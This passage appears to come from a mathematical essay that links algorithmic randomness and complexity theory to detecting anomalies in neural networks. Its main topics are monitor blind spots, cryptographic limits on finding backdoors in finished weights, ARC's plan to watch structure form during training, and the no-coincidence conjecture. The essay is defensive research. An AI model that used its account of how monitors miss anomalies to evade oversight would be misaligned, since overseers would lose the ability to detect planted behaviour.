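In theory, recording the activations adds nothing, because the input and the weights determine them. By conservation of randomness, no layer's activations can score higher than the input given the weights, up to a constant. In practice, the activations might make an anomaly much easier to find. A trigger spread thinly over thousands of pixels could drive a single unit in a late layer to an extreme value that a simple test would detect.

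### Pieces that cannot conspire

ARC's 2026 essay describes an informal hope that resembles independence of mechanisms, in which mechanistic analysis takes "a big, terrifying object" and breaks it into pieces that can't conspire against you. Making the pieces small is not enough. No single neuron can be deceptively aligned, but the author expects an analysis of one neuron at a time to fail, because deceptive alignment lies in how the components interact. The exclusive-or example is a small version of this problem, since its two parts are harmless and the anomaly exists only in their combination.

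The author suggests requiring each piece to be both simple and independent of the others. A neuron's response to the preceding activations is simple, but its behaviour is correlated with that of other neurons, so it meets only the first requirement. ARC's pieces are therefore usually terms in an estimate of the network's behaviour rather than parts of the network, and they need only be uncorrelated as far as a reasoner with limited computing power can tell.

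ARC also differs from Ebtekar and colleagues in treating independence as a first guess that may be wrong, whereas their theorem requires it to hold. When the guess is wrong, ARC expects that some argument explains why and could be used to correct the estimate. In the exclusive-or example, that argument would be the single sentence "the input equals the secret string". For a real network, the corresponding step would be to find what information an input and the weights share. The theorem provides a way to count the shared bits but no method for finding them.

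## What no algorithm, and no fast algorithm, can detect

We have to search for a short description to detect the information that an input shares with a network's weights, or any other regularity that raises the randomness deficiency. A search can find such a description, but in general it can't prove that none exists.

Suppose an activation record has a million bits and P makes each bit a fair coin toss. Someone gives us a 1,000-bit program in a language we fixed in advance. If we run it and it prints the record, we know the record's deficiency is at least 999,000 bits. It doesn't matter how they found the program, and no later discovery can lower that bound. No comparable check can show that a record is normal, however long we search.

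A monitor that must decide before the model's next action therefore has to use whatever score the search has reached by then. As with a compressor's score, the limit on false alarms still holds, but the monitor may miss an anomaly that a longer search would have caught.

### Every computable test has a blind spot

We can't avoid the open-ended search by finding a cleverer algorithm, because no universal test is computable. To prove this for a fair coin, suppose a program can compute the scores of a universal test U.

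1. For each length n, go through the n-bit strings in order until U gives one a score of 0. There must be one, since level 1 may flag at most half of them. Call it x.
2. Define a second test that gives x a score of n and every other n-bit string a score of 0. It flags one string at each level up to n, which is within the limit, and a program can carry it out because U is computable. It is therefore a valid Martin-Löf test.
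3. Since U is universal, its scores are at most some constant c below those of the second test, so U must give x a score of at least n - c.
4. But U gives x a score of 0, which is impossible once n is greater than c.

The phrase "the first n-bit string that passes U" is a short description of that string, which makes the string highly atypical even though it passes. Martin-Löf's pooled test avoids this contradiction because its scores may still rise, so we can never confirm that we have found the first string that passes.

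The same argument applies to any real detector that is a valid test and always stops with an answer. If its code takes 100,000 bits, the first million-bit record that it scores 0 has a deficiency of nearly 900,000 bits, because the code and a short instruction to search are enough to reproduce the record. We could patch the detector to catch this record, but the patched detector would miss another record for the same reason. The proof doesn't give an attacker a practical method, since finding the record could require running the detector on up to half of all million-bit strings.

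### Chaitin's theorem

Gregory Chaitin showed that trying to prove a record is normal, instead of computing its score, almost always fails. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, and it is sound if it proves only true statements. By Chaitin's theorem, a sound formal system can prove only finitely many strings to be highly complex. *Randomness* gives a short proof and credits Janis Barzdins with an earlier argument of this type.

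If a proof system that takes 10,000 bits to describe can prove that some million-bit string has no description shorter than itself, the system has proved something false. A program can go through all possible proofs in order until it finds the first one with such a conclusion, then print the string it concerns. The program needs 10,000 bits for the system, about 20 for the number one million, and a fixed number for the search instructions, so the printed string has a description of little more than 10,000 bits.

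The argument works for any claimed complexity well above 10,000 bits, so no proof in this system can show that a particular million-bit record has a deficiency much below 990,000. Yet we know, by counting the possible programs, that all but about one in a million of these records have deficiencies of at most about 20.

Adding the axiom "this string is highly complex" wouldn't help, because it only assumes what we wanted to prove. The axiom has to contain the string, so the new system takes over a million bits to describe and the contradiction disappears.

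If we know that a record came from P, the limit on false alarms applies without examining the record, so none of this makes us less confident about it. A monitor has a harder task because it has to examine a record to decide whether it came from P.

### Knowing exactly how much a test flags

A Martin-Löf test sets only an upper bound on its false-alarm rate. The true rate may be far lower, and in general no algorithm can calculate it. *Schnorr randomness for noncomputable measures* (Rute, 2016) explains that Claus-Peter Schnorr wanted a more constructive theory. In a Schnorr test, the probability of each flagged set must be computable, meaning that a program can calculate it to any desired precision. The odd-position test is a Schnorr test because we can count exactly how many strings it flags.

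For finite strings, we can use this requirement to decide when to stop searching. Suppose a program lists the five-bit strings that reach level 3, and we know there are exactly four. Once four have appeared, every other string must score below 3. *Randomness* applies the same method to equations. If we know how many equations on a list have whole-number solutions, we can search for solutions until we have solved that many, and the rest must have none.

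A Schnorr test for finite strings is therefore computable, and by the earlier proof it can't be universal. The same is true for infinite sequences. For every Schnorr test, some sequence that a program can print in full passes the test, even though such a sequence is obviously not random. (Rute writes that the sequence "fails" the test, but by the paper's own definitions it must pass.)

We can construct such a sequence from a flagged set with a probability of at most 1/2. We calculate the flagged share of the sequences starting with 0 and of those starting with 1, and choose the first toss with the smaller share. We choose each later toss in the same way. The resulting sequence never enters the flagged set, because the test would then have to flag every continuation of some opening segment, and the flagged share stays below 1 at every step, even with small rounding errors. The construction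 fails for an ordinary Martin-Löf test because the test may later flag the rest of a group that looks almost unflagged.

Schnorr tests still detect violations of the familiar statistical laws. Zaffora Blando notes that the proportion of heads tends to a half in any sequence that passes every Schnorr test. The dissertation also describes a stricter kind of test, in which a program must be able to produce a complete, finite list of the opening segments that the test flags at each level. Some sequences pass every test of this kind even though their proportion of heads does not tend to a half.

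The designer of a detector can therefore know its exact false-alarm rate, if P is right, and still test for many kinds of anomaly. But no single detector of this kind can catch everything the others would.

### Records of a fixed length

The theorems concern methods that must work for strings of every length. If a network's records all have the same length, there are only finitely many possible records, each with a definite score, so some program contains the complete table of scores. But the theorems rule out a general method for constructing such tables.

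The program can store the first digits of Chaitin's number Ω instead of the whole table. Ω is the probability that a computer with prefix-free programs eventually stops if coin tosses supply its program. Suppose we know the first 10,000 binary digits of Ω. We run all programs side by side and add 2^-L to a total whenever a program of L bits stops. Once the total reaches the number given by our digits, no other program of up to 10,000 bits can stop, because it would push the total above Ω. We then know every output of programs up to this size, and can read off the complexity of any string they produce.

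These digits would also settle any mathematical conjecture that a single counterexample could refute, if a program of under 10,000 bits could search for one. But *Randomness* points out that the time needed to use the digits grows faster than any computable function of their number, so they would be useless in practice even if we had them.

Shen makes a related point about hash functions, which condense data of any size into a short fingerprint. If a hash function is secure, finding two inputs with the same fingerprint should be infeasible. Such pairs must exist, because there are more inputs than fingerprints, and a program that contains one pair can print it immediately. Shen concludes that calling a specific function secure in this sense is a statement about the current state of the art, which holds only until somebody finds a pair. Similarly, a fast and accurate detector for one particular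 network might exist without anyone knowing how to find it.

Searching for short programs one by one becomes impractical as the programs get longer. There are about 10^30 strings of 100 bits. A machine that ran a billion billion of them as programs every second would need about 40,000 years to run them all, even if every program stopped immediately.

### Adding a time limit

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. If t(n) = n², for example, a program for a 1,000-bit string may take up to a million steps.

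K^t is computable, because we can run every program up to about the length of the record x and stop each one when its time runs out. This lets us certify that x has no short, fast description, but it takes exponential time, because there are about 2^n programs to try when x has n bits. If somebody gives us a program, we can quickly check whether it outputs x within the time limit, just as we can quickly check a proposed solution to any problem in NP.

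Replacing K with K^t in the randomness deficiency gives a time-bounded score. A time limit never makes the shortest description shorter, so it never raises the score, and the bound on false alarms still holds.

### Strings that pass every fast test

A pseudorandom generator is a fast algorithm that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Shen gives the standard definition, which requires that every test of polynomial size accept the generator's outputs with nearly the same probability as it accepts truly random strings.

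Suppose a generator turns an n-bit seed into a 2n-bit output. If P is the fair-coin distribution, its code for the output uses 2n bits. The seed and the generator's c-bit program together describe the same output in n + c bits, so the deficiency is at least n - c. With a 100,000-bit seed and a 5,000-bit program, the deficiency is at least 95,000 bits. Fair coin tosses would produce one of the generator's outputs with probability at most 2^-100,000.

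A fast test at level 20 flags at most about one truly random string in a million. If it flagged even 1% of the generator's outputs, it would distinguish them from coin tosses, which the definition rules out. The test therefore flags them hardly more often than truly random strings. This argument applies only to tests chosen before someone draws the seed, because afterwards anyone can write a test that flags that particular output.

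We could detect the pattern by trying every seed if we had unlimited time, or by running the generator just once if we already knew the right seed.

A fast search can miss even more than n bits. *The program is still there* (2026) considers strings of length ℓ² made from seeds of about ℓ bits. If pseudorandom generators exist, then for large ℓ any polynomial-time algorithm has at most a negligible chance of finding a fast program at most half as long as the string. For ℓ = 1,000, a million-bit string would have a description of around 1,000 bits, but a fast search couldn't find even a 500,000-bit description. If P = NP, however, a fast algorithm could find the shortest fast program for the string one bit at a time.

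Because the generator is fast, its outputs also have high time-bounded deficiency, even though no fast test detects them. An object's deficiency and its score on the best e-test agree up to a constant when time is unlimited, but they can differ by almost the whole score when time is limited. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) similarly proves that, if one-way functions exist, time-bounded complexity for infinite sequences no longer matches polynomial-time dimension, a measure of a sequence's randomness relative to fast algorithms.

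### One-way functions

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert for typical outputs. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because recovering the primes from their product seems to be hard. As Shen explains, pseudorandom generators exist if and only if one-way functions do, but their existence is an unproven assumption. It would imply that P ≠ NP, and nobody knows whether the converse holds.

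Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. This holds for any polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1+ε)n, for some ε > 0. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every fast randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings. If p(n) = n², for example, every such algorithm is wrong on at least one in a million 1,000-bit strings.

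To see why the two are related, consider a function that takes a program, runs it for t steps and returns what it printed. The function is easy to compute, but inverting it means finding a program that prints a given string within t steps, and the length of the shortest such program is K^t. In the other direction, an algorithm that always computed K^t correctly could recognise pseudorandom strings, because they have a much lower K^t than nearly all truly random strings. The full proof is harder because it must handle algorithms that are right only most of the time.

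K^t is easy to approximate for most strings, because we can guess that every n-bit string has a complexity of about n. It is difficult to compute the exact value, or to recognise the rare strings with much shorter descriptions, which are the ones an anomaly detector is meant to find.

*On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024) bears more directly on detectors that use compressors. It proves that one-way functions exist if and only if some distribution can be sampled quickly but has samples that are hard on average to compress almost optimally. Roughly speaking, if one-way functions don't exist, fast compressors could usually get close to the shortest description for data from any such distribution, so their scores would be nearly as good as the true deficiency. If one-way functions do exist, there will be some data that no fast compressor can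 compress almost optimally.

Recent papers examine whether it would be enough to make the weaker assumption that no fast algorithm computes time-bounded complexity correctly for every string. *Hardness Along the Boundary* (Liu and Pass, 2025) shows that it is enough for a version of the problem restricted to strings that are random or only just short of random, in the time-bounded sense. The proof needs a strong assumption about how well deterministic algorithms can replace randomised ones. *One-Way Functions and Boundary Hardness of Randomized Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity* (Liu and Pass, 2026) uses a more standard assumption of this kind to show that if the exact problem is hard for some strings, it is also hard on average. Earlier results covered only a version with a gap between the random and non-random strings.

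Quantum computers have a similar limit. *Quantum Meta-Complexity Is All You Need* (2026) links one-way puzzles, a quantum counterpart of one-way functions, to the average-case hardness of a time-bounded quantum complexity measure. The result uses an exponential time bound, and extending it to polynomial time depends on an unproven conjecture.

Chaitin's theorem and the Liu-Pass theorem both limit what we can learn about a string's shortest description. But *Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) points out that the Liu-Pass theorem concerns time-bounded descriptions, not proofs that a string is random, and that nobody has found a theorem connecting the two limits.

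### Mechanism scores under a time limit

Time limits also affect the method for tracing an anomaly to one mechanism. The proof that mechanism scores add up uses the rule that the shortest description of a pair (x, y) is as long as the shortest description of x plus the shortest description of y given x. According to *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension*, Longpré and Mocas showed in 1993 that a symmetry behind this rule fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

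For example, suppose x and y should each be 1,000 independent coin tosses, with x produced first. In one run, x is a scrambled version of y, and the scrambling is quick to do but slow to undo. We can describe the pair with the 1,000 bits of y and the instruction to scramble them, so the pair's deficiency is close to 1,000.

With unlimited time, the mechanism that produces y gets nearly all of this score, because a program that can read x can undo the scrambling and print y. With a time limit and strong enough scrambling, no short program can do this quickly. Both mechanisms then score close to zero, but the time-bounded score of the pair is still close to 1,000.

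A monitor would miss this anomaly if it tested only one mechanism at a time, but would find it immediately if it scrambled y and compared the result with x. So to use these scores under a time limit, we may need to test descriptions that run against the causal order, even when we know the causal diagram and the mechanisms are independent.

### Watching the structure form

Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour cannot be detected by any efficient inspection of a model's finished weights. ARC accepts that standard mechanistic analysis of finished weights could be hopeless in the worst case if indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is a method of making programs unreadable without changing what they do. Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, describe a strong consensus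 among cryptographers that it probably exists.

ARC's response is to watch training and record each new structure as it forms in the weights. The pseudorandom generator shows why this might work. Anyone who watched the generator run knows the seed and can confirm where the string came from, even though nobody can quickly recover the seed from the finished string.

ARC hopes to do something similar for everything a model learns. Each time training adds a fact to the model, the monitor would give that fact to ARC's estimator, which predicts how often the model will behave badly. For example, if the model learned that certain chemicals make refrigerators work better but damage the ozone layer, the estimator would have the same fact and could account for a harmful plan that relied on it. ARC thinks extracting all such facts from a finished model is probably infeasible, but that extracting them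 during training may be possible.

This plan requires access to the training process. Someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights, and watching the original training wouldn't reveal a change made afterwards. Even a complete record of the weights at every step is only a list of numbers, so the monitor also has to identify the structure that each update adds. ARC has not yet shown how to do this for a real network.

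ARC also sees a similarity between watching a network train and describing it with a series of longer and faster programs, as ARC suggested for AlphaZero, but says it doesn't fully understand the connection.

The cryptographic limit applies to inspecting the weights alone. In attack detection, the monitor also has the triggering input. That input may make a pattern easy to confirm even when nobody could have found it quickly from the weights, just as knowing the seed of a pseudorandom string makes it easy to confirm how the string was generated.

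## The no-coincidence conjecture as a randomness test for circuits

The seed of a pseudorandom string is hard to find but easy to check. ARC's no-coincidence conjecture similarly proposes that if a circuit has an extremely improbable property, anyone with the right hint can quickly confirm that the circuit contains unusual structure. The conjecture has nearly the same form as a randomness test, although ARC doesn't present it as one.

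The idea comes from Timothy Gowers, who asked why mathematicians trust some unproved statements. Most believe, for example, that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π. If 11% of the first million digits were 3s, the excess would be 33 standard deviations, and random digits would produce it with a probability below 2^-750. Gowers's principle is that a coincidence this outrageous must have a reason. Nobody can see a reason for any digit to appear more often than the others in π, so mathematicians expect them all to be equally common.

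Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, distinguishes Gowers's principle from ordinary induction. After seeing too many 3s in the first million digits, someone reasoning by induction would expect too many in the next million. Gowers's principle implies only that the excess has an explanation, which might show that the excess does not continue.

A reason in this sense doesn't have to be a proof. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are usually slightly ahead of those that leave a remainder of 1, a pattern called Chebyshev's bias. ARC notes that mathematicians understand informally why this happens, but could prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, reports that Levent Alpöge and the AI model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. That proof alone doesn't prove the bias, because the known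 argument also needs an assumption about the zeros of certain functions that the hypothesis doesn't imply.

### Circuits that avoid the zeros

In a reversible circuit, every gate gives different outputs for different inputs, so the circuit's output determines its input. ARC considers reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits. We call such a circuit C zero-avoiding if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. ARC writes this property as P(C). A circuit that flips every bit is zero-avoiding, since it turns n final zeros into n final ones.

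To estimate how often a random circuit has this property, ARC treats it as a random shuffle of all 2^3n strings.

1. There are 2^2n inputs that end in n zeros, because the other 2n bits can be anything.
2. Each of their outputs ends in n zeros with probability 2^-n.
3. If the outputs are roughly independent, the chance that none of them ends in n zeros is (1 - 2^-n)^(2^2n).
4. For a large number N, (1 - 1/N)^N is about 1/e. Here N is 2^n and the exponent is N², so the chance is about e^-N, or e^(-2^n).

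For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and we would expect 1,024 of their outputs to end in ten zeros too. The chance that none does is about 10^-445.

The conjecture says that there is a verifier, an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and takes a circuit and an advice string as inputs, such that:

- for every zero-avoiding circuit, some advice string of polynomial length makes the verifier accept;
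- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes it accept.

For the circuit that flips every bit, the advice could point out the flips. ARC expects a suitable verifier to read advice written in a formal language for describing structure, much as a proof checker reads proofs. The conjecture doesn't require the advice to be understandable to people.

ARC rejected two simpler versions. The first was about single-bit circuits that always return 1. A verifier could check that property fairly well without advice by running the circuit on a few random inputs. Also, many natural kinds of random circuit return the same answer for almost every input, so the property isn't surprising. The second version was about circuits that turn 2n bits into n bits and never return all zeros. Testing a few random inputs no longer helps much, but the outputs of random circuits still tend to collapse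 to a constant. Reversible circuits can't do this, because they never map two inputs to the same output.

The choice of gates also matters, because some gates make the conjecture trivial. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, so a circuit made only of Toffoli gates maps the all-zeros input to itself. No such circuit is zero-avoiding, so a verifier that rejected every circuit would satisfy the conjecture. ARC's suggested distribution avoids this by choosing each gate at random from all 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. A random circuit has n² layers, and each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three, with one gate acting on each group.

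### Why 99% and not 100%

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a fast algorithm can check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether a circuit is zero-avoiding is in coNP, because a single input that breaks the rule proves that the circuit is not zero-avoiding. A short proof that a circuit is zero-avoiding would have to show that none of the 2^(2n) relevant inputs breaks the rule.

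ARC shows that this question is as hard as any in coNP. Take any ordinary circuit B that reads n bits and returns 0 or 1. Build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything unchanged if B(x) = 1, and flips every bit of z if B(x) = 0. When z is all zeros, the output ends in n zeros exactly when B(x) = 1. The new circuit is therefore zero-avoiding if and only if B never returns 1. (ARC's footnote has this the wrong way round, but the construction works.)

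Suppose we replace 99% with 100%, so that the verifier must reject every circuit that isn't zero-avoiding. The advice would then be a short, checkable proof that a circuit is zero-avoiding. By the construction above, it would also prove that B never returns 1. Deciding whether a circuit ever returns 1 is NP-complete, so every problem in coNP would have short proofs and NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP = coNP, such a verifier exists.

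Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP differ, and Hilton says ARC does too. Hilton thinks the 99% version is much easier because 99% of random objects look random, but not all of them do. The verifier only has to confirm that a circuit has some structure that is rare in random circuits and could make it zero-avoiding, without deciding whether it actually is.

For example, the circuits in ARC's construction all pass x and y through unchanged, which a random circuit almost never does. A verifier given this fact as advice could therefore accept all of them without determining whether B ever returns 1.

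### The verifier as a randomness test

The comparison with Martin-Löf tests is an inference that ARC does not state. In this comparison, random reversible circuits provide the reference distribution. The flagged set consists of every circuit for which some advice string makes the verifier accept, and it may contain at most 1% of random circuits.

Advice replaces the open-ended search in a Martin-Löf test. If we were told how many steps that search needed to flag a string, we could run it for that long and check. The verifier works the same way, except that the advice length and checking time have polynomial limits. Without the advice, we could try every possible advice string, which would take exponential time but eventually end.

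The conjecture also requires the verifier to accept every zero-avoiding circuit, which rules out a verifier that rejects everything. A Martin-Löf test has no comparable requirement. So the conjecture limits misses as well as false alarms, but only for one property that ARC chose in advance.

With unlimited time, we could meet both requirements by running the circuit on all 2^(2n) relevant inputs and flagging it only if none broke the rule. We could also detect these circuits by their randomness deficiency. If a fraction 2^-r of random circuits are zero-avoiding, we can save r bits by describing such a circuit by its position in a list of all zero-avoiding circuits, so its deficiency is at least r minus a constant. But producing that list takes exponential time. If the conjecture is true, each of these circuits also has structure that a fast algorithm can confirm when given a hint.

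Hiding a circuit's pattern is not enough to refute the conjecture. If a fast program obfuscated the circuit, the original circuit and the program's random choices can serve as the advice, because the verifier can repeat the obfuscation and compare the results. But the conjecture is only that good advice exists, and someone who receives only the obfuscated circuit may have no practical way to find it.

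Acceptance by itself is weak evidence. Up to 10,000 of a million random circuits could have advice that the verifier accepts. Some false alarms also seem unavoidable. ARC's example is a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2^n settings of those 2n bits end in n zeros, and each has a 2^-n chance of breaking the rule, so we expect one violation. About 1/e of such circuits, or 37%, have none. The verifier must accept these, and since nothing visible distinguishes them from the other 63%, it will presumably accept those too.

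### How rare is outrageous?

In the discussion under ARC's post, Hilton says that a coincidence needs a reason only if its probability is much smaller than 2^-k, where k is the number of bits we used to select it. For example, if it takes 10 bits to specify one of 1,024 possibilities, and each has a 1% chance of coming true, we should expect about ten to come true for no reason. This is the same correction as in the 85-heads example.

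We can apply the rule to ARC's circuits by counting the bits needed to specify one. For n = 10, a random circuit has 100 layers of ten gates, and specifying the wiring and the gates takes up to about 26,000 bits. The estimated probability that such a circuit is zero-avoiding is e^-1024, or about 2^-1,477, so we should expect a vast number of them to be zero-avoiding by luck. For n = 20, a circuit takes about 231,000 bits, but the estimate falls to about 2^-1,513,000, so we shouldn't expect even one of the 2^231,000 circuits to be zero-avoiding by luck.

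| n | Bits to specify a circuit | Bits of rarity | Lucky cases expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26,000 | 1,477 | Yes |
| 17 | 139,000 | 189,000 | No |
| 20 | 231,000 | 1,513,000 | No |

On these figures, luck is no longer a good explanation once n reaches 17. Lucky circuits at smaller n don't count against the conjecture, because a verifier can test every input when n is small.

Zero-avoiding circuits exist for n = 20. One of them flips every bit in the first layer and does nothing in the other 399. Its probability is at least about 2^-231,000, which is far above the estimate. The estimate is therefore badly wrong as a statement about all circuits. The conjecture depends on what the exceptions are like, and ARC thinks that every one of them has structure. This circuit does, since 7,980 of its 8,000 gates do nothing, and a random circuit would rarely have even one such gate.

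ARC has used a similar count, which it calls surprise accounting, to judge explanations. One example is a small circuit that returns TRUE for all 256 inputs. If each output were a coin toss, this would be a 256-bit coincidence, but ARC's best explanation takes only 23 bits. The 23-bit figure depends on an assumed distribution over circuits, in which each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR. Hilton calls that choice somewhat arbitrary and says how to choose a distribution remains unresolved.

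### Luck, long proofs and irreducible computations

Some critics in the post's comments expect coincidences to happen for no reason. The simplest argument is that mathematics contains so many facts that some must be flukes. The selection rule mostly addresses this argument for zero-avoiding circuits, because their estimated rarity grows exponentially with n while the number of bits in a circuit grows only polynomially, but it doesn't rule out luck completely. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could prove that no circuit is zero-avoiding by chance.

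Another objection uses Gödel's speed-up theorem, which implies that some short statements have only astronomically long proofs. Some patterns also hold for an enormous range of numbers before they break. The critic thinks it would be strange if every surprising pattern had a short explanation. Hilton replies that the advice doesn't have to be a proof. The verifier may accept circuits that aren't zero-avoiding, so it can act on an informal argument like the one for Chebyshev's bias. The critic answers that any system of informal arguments will have blind spots, just as proof systems do. That seems right for mathematics in general, but refuting the conjecture would require zero-avoiding circuits that fall in those blind spots, and nobody in the discussion constructs such a circuit.

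A related objection comes from Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that we often can't predict what a simple system will do except by running it. If an arbitrary program stops after exactly 100 steps, there may be no further explanation. ARC can accept this, because such facts aren't surprising. Many programs stop at some point, and it takes several bits to pick out one that stops at step 100. The principle covers only coincidences too rare for such selection to explain.

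Another commenter argued that nobody could exhibit a counterexample. Showing that a family of circuits refutes the conjecture would require a proof that the circuits are zero-avoiding, and that proof could serve as their advice. Eric Neyman, who wrote ARC's post, thinks this argument applies only to constructive disproofs of the conjecture. A mathematician might still prove that every verifier misses some circuit without identifying that circuit.

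### Lowering the limit of 1%

The 99% figure is fairly arbitrary. Neyman calls it a lazy way to avoid claiming too much when stating a "spicy" conjecture, one that many theoretical computer scientists think is false. Neyman suspects the limit on false alarms could be exponentially small in n instead of 1%. It could also be any chosen fraction ε, with longer advice or a slower verifier for smaller ε.

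The trade-off resembles the one between levels in a Martin-Löf test. As Neyman explains, the fewer circuits the verifier may flag, the more thorough its checks must be. With a limit of 1%, it might flag any circuit whose mix of gates is slightly unusual. With a limit of one in a million, it could flag only much more unusual mixes, and it would need other checks to catch the zero-avoiding circuits this one now missed. A Martin-Löf test can become stricter by dropping objects from its flagged set, but this verifier must still flag every zero-avoiding circuit.

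*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (De Bona, 2025) shows how a verifier with a 1% limit on false alarms might yield stricter verifiers. A false alarm is a circuit that the verifier accepts although it isn't zero-avoiding.

1. We can confirm a false alarm quickly if somebody supplies the advice and an input that breaks the rule. Recognising false alarms is therefore an NP problem.
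2. Recognising circuits that aren't zero-avoiding is one of the hardest problems in NP, so a fast algorithm can translate any other NP problem into it. We can therefore translate each false alarm into a circuit that isn't zero-avoiding, and every other circuit into one that is.
3. The new verifier accepts a circuit only if the old one accepts both the circuit and its translation, each with its own advice.
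4. A zero-avoiding circuit still passes, because its translation is also zero-avoiding.
5. A false alarm passes only if its translation is another false alarm.

The old verifier would reject about 99% of the translated false alarms if they looked like random circuits. But they are not random, and the verifier might accept all of them. De Bona therefore adds an assumption, Reduction-Regularity, that we can always find a translation for which at least some fixed fraction δ of these circuits fail the second check. De Bona finds this plausible because passing a circuit through several translations would probably remove any structure that causes the verifier to accept it wrongly.

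Each round then multiplies the false-alarm rate by at most 1 - δ. Getting the rate from 1% to below one in a million takes 14 rounds if δ is one half and 917 if δ is 1%.

A translation may turn a circuit of size s into one of size s², and each round can square the verifier's running time. After 14 rounds, a verifier that began with s steps could need up to about s^16,384. That is still a polynomial, so it satisfies the conjecture, but no computer could run it.

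Hilton replied that the stricter conjecture seems plausible with this running time, and that deriving it without the extra assumption wouldn't make ARC's principle much less credible. But Hilton saw no reason why the extra assumption should be true. De Bona also mentioned a stronger assumption under which the running time might grow only in proportion to log(1/ε). Neyman pointed out that, because there are only exponentially many circuits of a given size, we could then make ε smaller than the share of a single circuit and still have a fast verifier. The verifier would make no mistakes, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman doubted that anyone could show this so easily. De Bona agreed that the faster running time also depended on an optimistic assumption about the translations.

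De Bona leans towards thinking that the conjecture is false but expects it to be hard to refute. If NP equalled coNP, the conjecture would be true, so refuting it would prove that NP ≠ coNP, and therefore that P ≠ NP. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a proof or a refutation. ARC says a refutation might lead it to lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense and to change direction.

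### Triangles and small circuits

Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the principle on graphs, where it turned out to be true. Hilton describes a graph with three groups of n points, in which each pair of points from different groups is connected with a probability of about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, that probability is 1%, and the graph has about 3 million edges. The number of triangles with one corner in each group is about a million, with a standard deviation of about 2,000. ARC counts the number of triangles as outrageous if it grows faster than n^1.75, which is 10 million for this n.

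There is a verifier that accepts every sufficiently large graph with that many triangles, if it gets the right advice, and accepts almost no random graphs. It runs in time proportional to the number of edges. This limit matters because a slower verifier could count the triangles.

Hilton's hint for a more general version, with polygons instead of triangles, is to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices, which suggests how the advice might work. We can record the edges between two groups as a matrix and subtract the average. If the edges are random, this matrix can't stretch any vector by much more than a factor of about n^0.25. An outrageous number of triangles requires either too many edges or a matrix that stretches some vector further. The advice can be that vector, and checking it takes one pass through the edges.

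Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result to polygons and to permanents, matrix quantities that are very hard to compute exactly. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to be a serious test. In these settings, all the outrageous cases may have the same few kinds of structure, whereas a circuit can contain any computation.

There is little direct evidence that the conjecture holds for circuits. One commenter asked why a zero-avoiding circuit picked at random should have a short explanation. Neyman answered that ARC had experimented with small reversible circuits and found that the zero-avoiding ones had very obvious structure, but acknowledged that this does not settle the question for large circuits. Any structure in a circuit with few gates would probably be obvious whether or not the conjecture is true.

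### A version for wide neural networks

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) look for neural networks that could replace the reversible circuits. When the weights are random, the network's outputs for different inputs must be nearly independent, because otherwise a property that looks rare may not be.

Whether this happens depends on the activation function, which each unit applies to its total input. Dunbar and Aaronson prove, using an approximation for very wide networks, that the outputs become nearly independent exactly when this function is nonlinear and averages zero over a standard bell curve. Tanh meets both conditions, but the common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails the second because its average is positive.

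The proof tracks the correlation between the network's responses to two inputs from layer to layer. With ReLU, two responses that start uncorrelated have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer and 0.49 after two, and the correlation keeps rising towards 1. A deep random ReLU network therefore responds to almost all inputs in nearly the same way. If we subtract 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, from ReLU so that its average is zero, small correlations shrink by about a quarter at each layer.

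Dunbar and Aaronson's conjecture concerns tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs. The surprising property is that none of the 2^n possible input lists of 1s and -1s makes every output negative. The rest of the conjecture follows ARC's version, including the 99% clause. Dunbar and Aaronson say they are agnostic about whether the conjecture is true.

As stated, the property doesn't seem to be rare. A given input makes all n outputs negative with probability about 2^-n, and there are 2^n inputs, so we should expect about one such input. If the outputs behave independently, about 37% of random networks have no such input. The verifier would have to accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random networks, which is impossible. (This calculation is an inference and does not come from the paper.) A natural repair is to consider only half the outputs. For n = 20, we would then expect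 2^10 inputs that make all ten of those outputs negative, and the chance of there being none would be about e^-1024, if the outputs were close enough to independent.

The outputs of a random neural network may not be very independent. Dunbar and Aaronson note that random reversible circuits of polynomial size have exponentially small dependence between their outputs, but they could establish only polynomially small dependence for neural networks. Reducing it further may require exponentially wide networks.

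Even a successful version would use random weights as its reference distribution. This suits ARC, which most wants to explain the coincidence that a trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, but it doesn't help us tell a normal trained network from one with a backdoor.

### Estimates that fail for a reason

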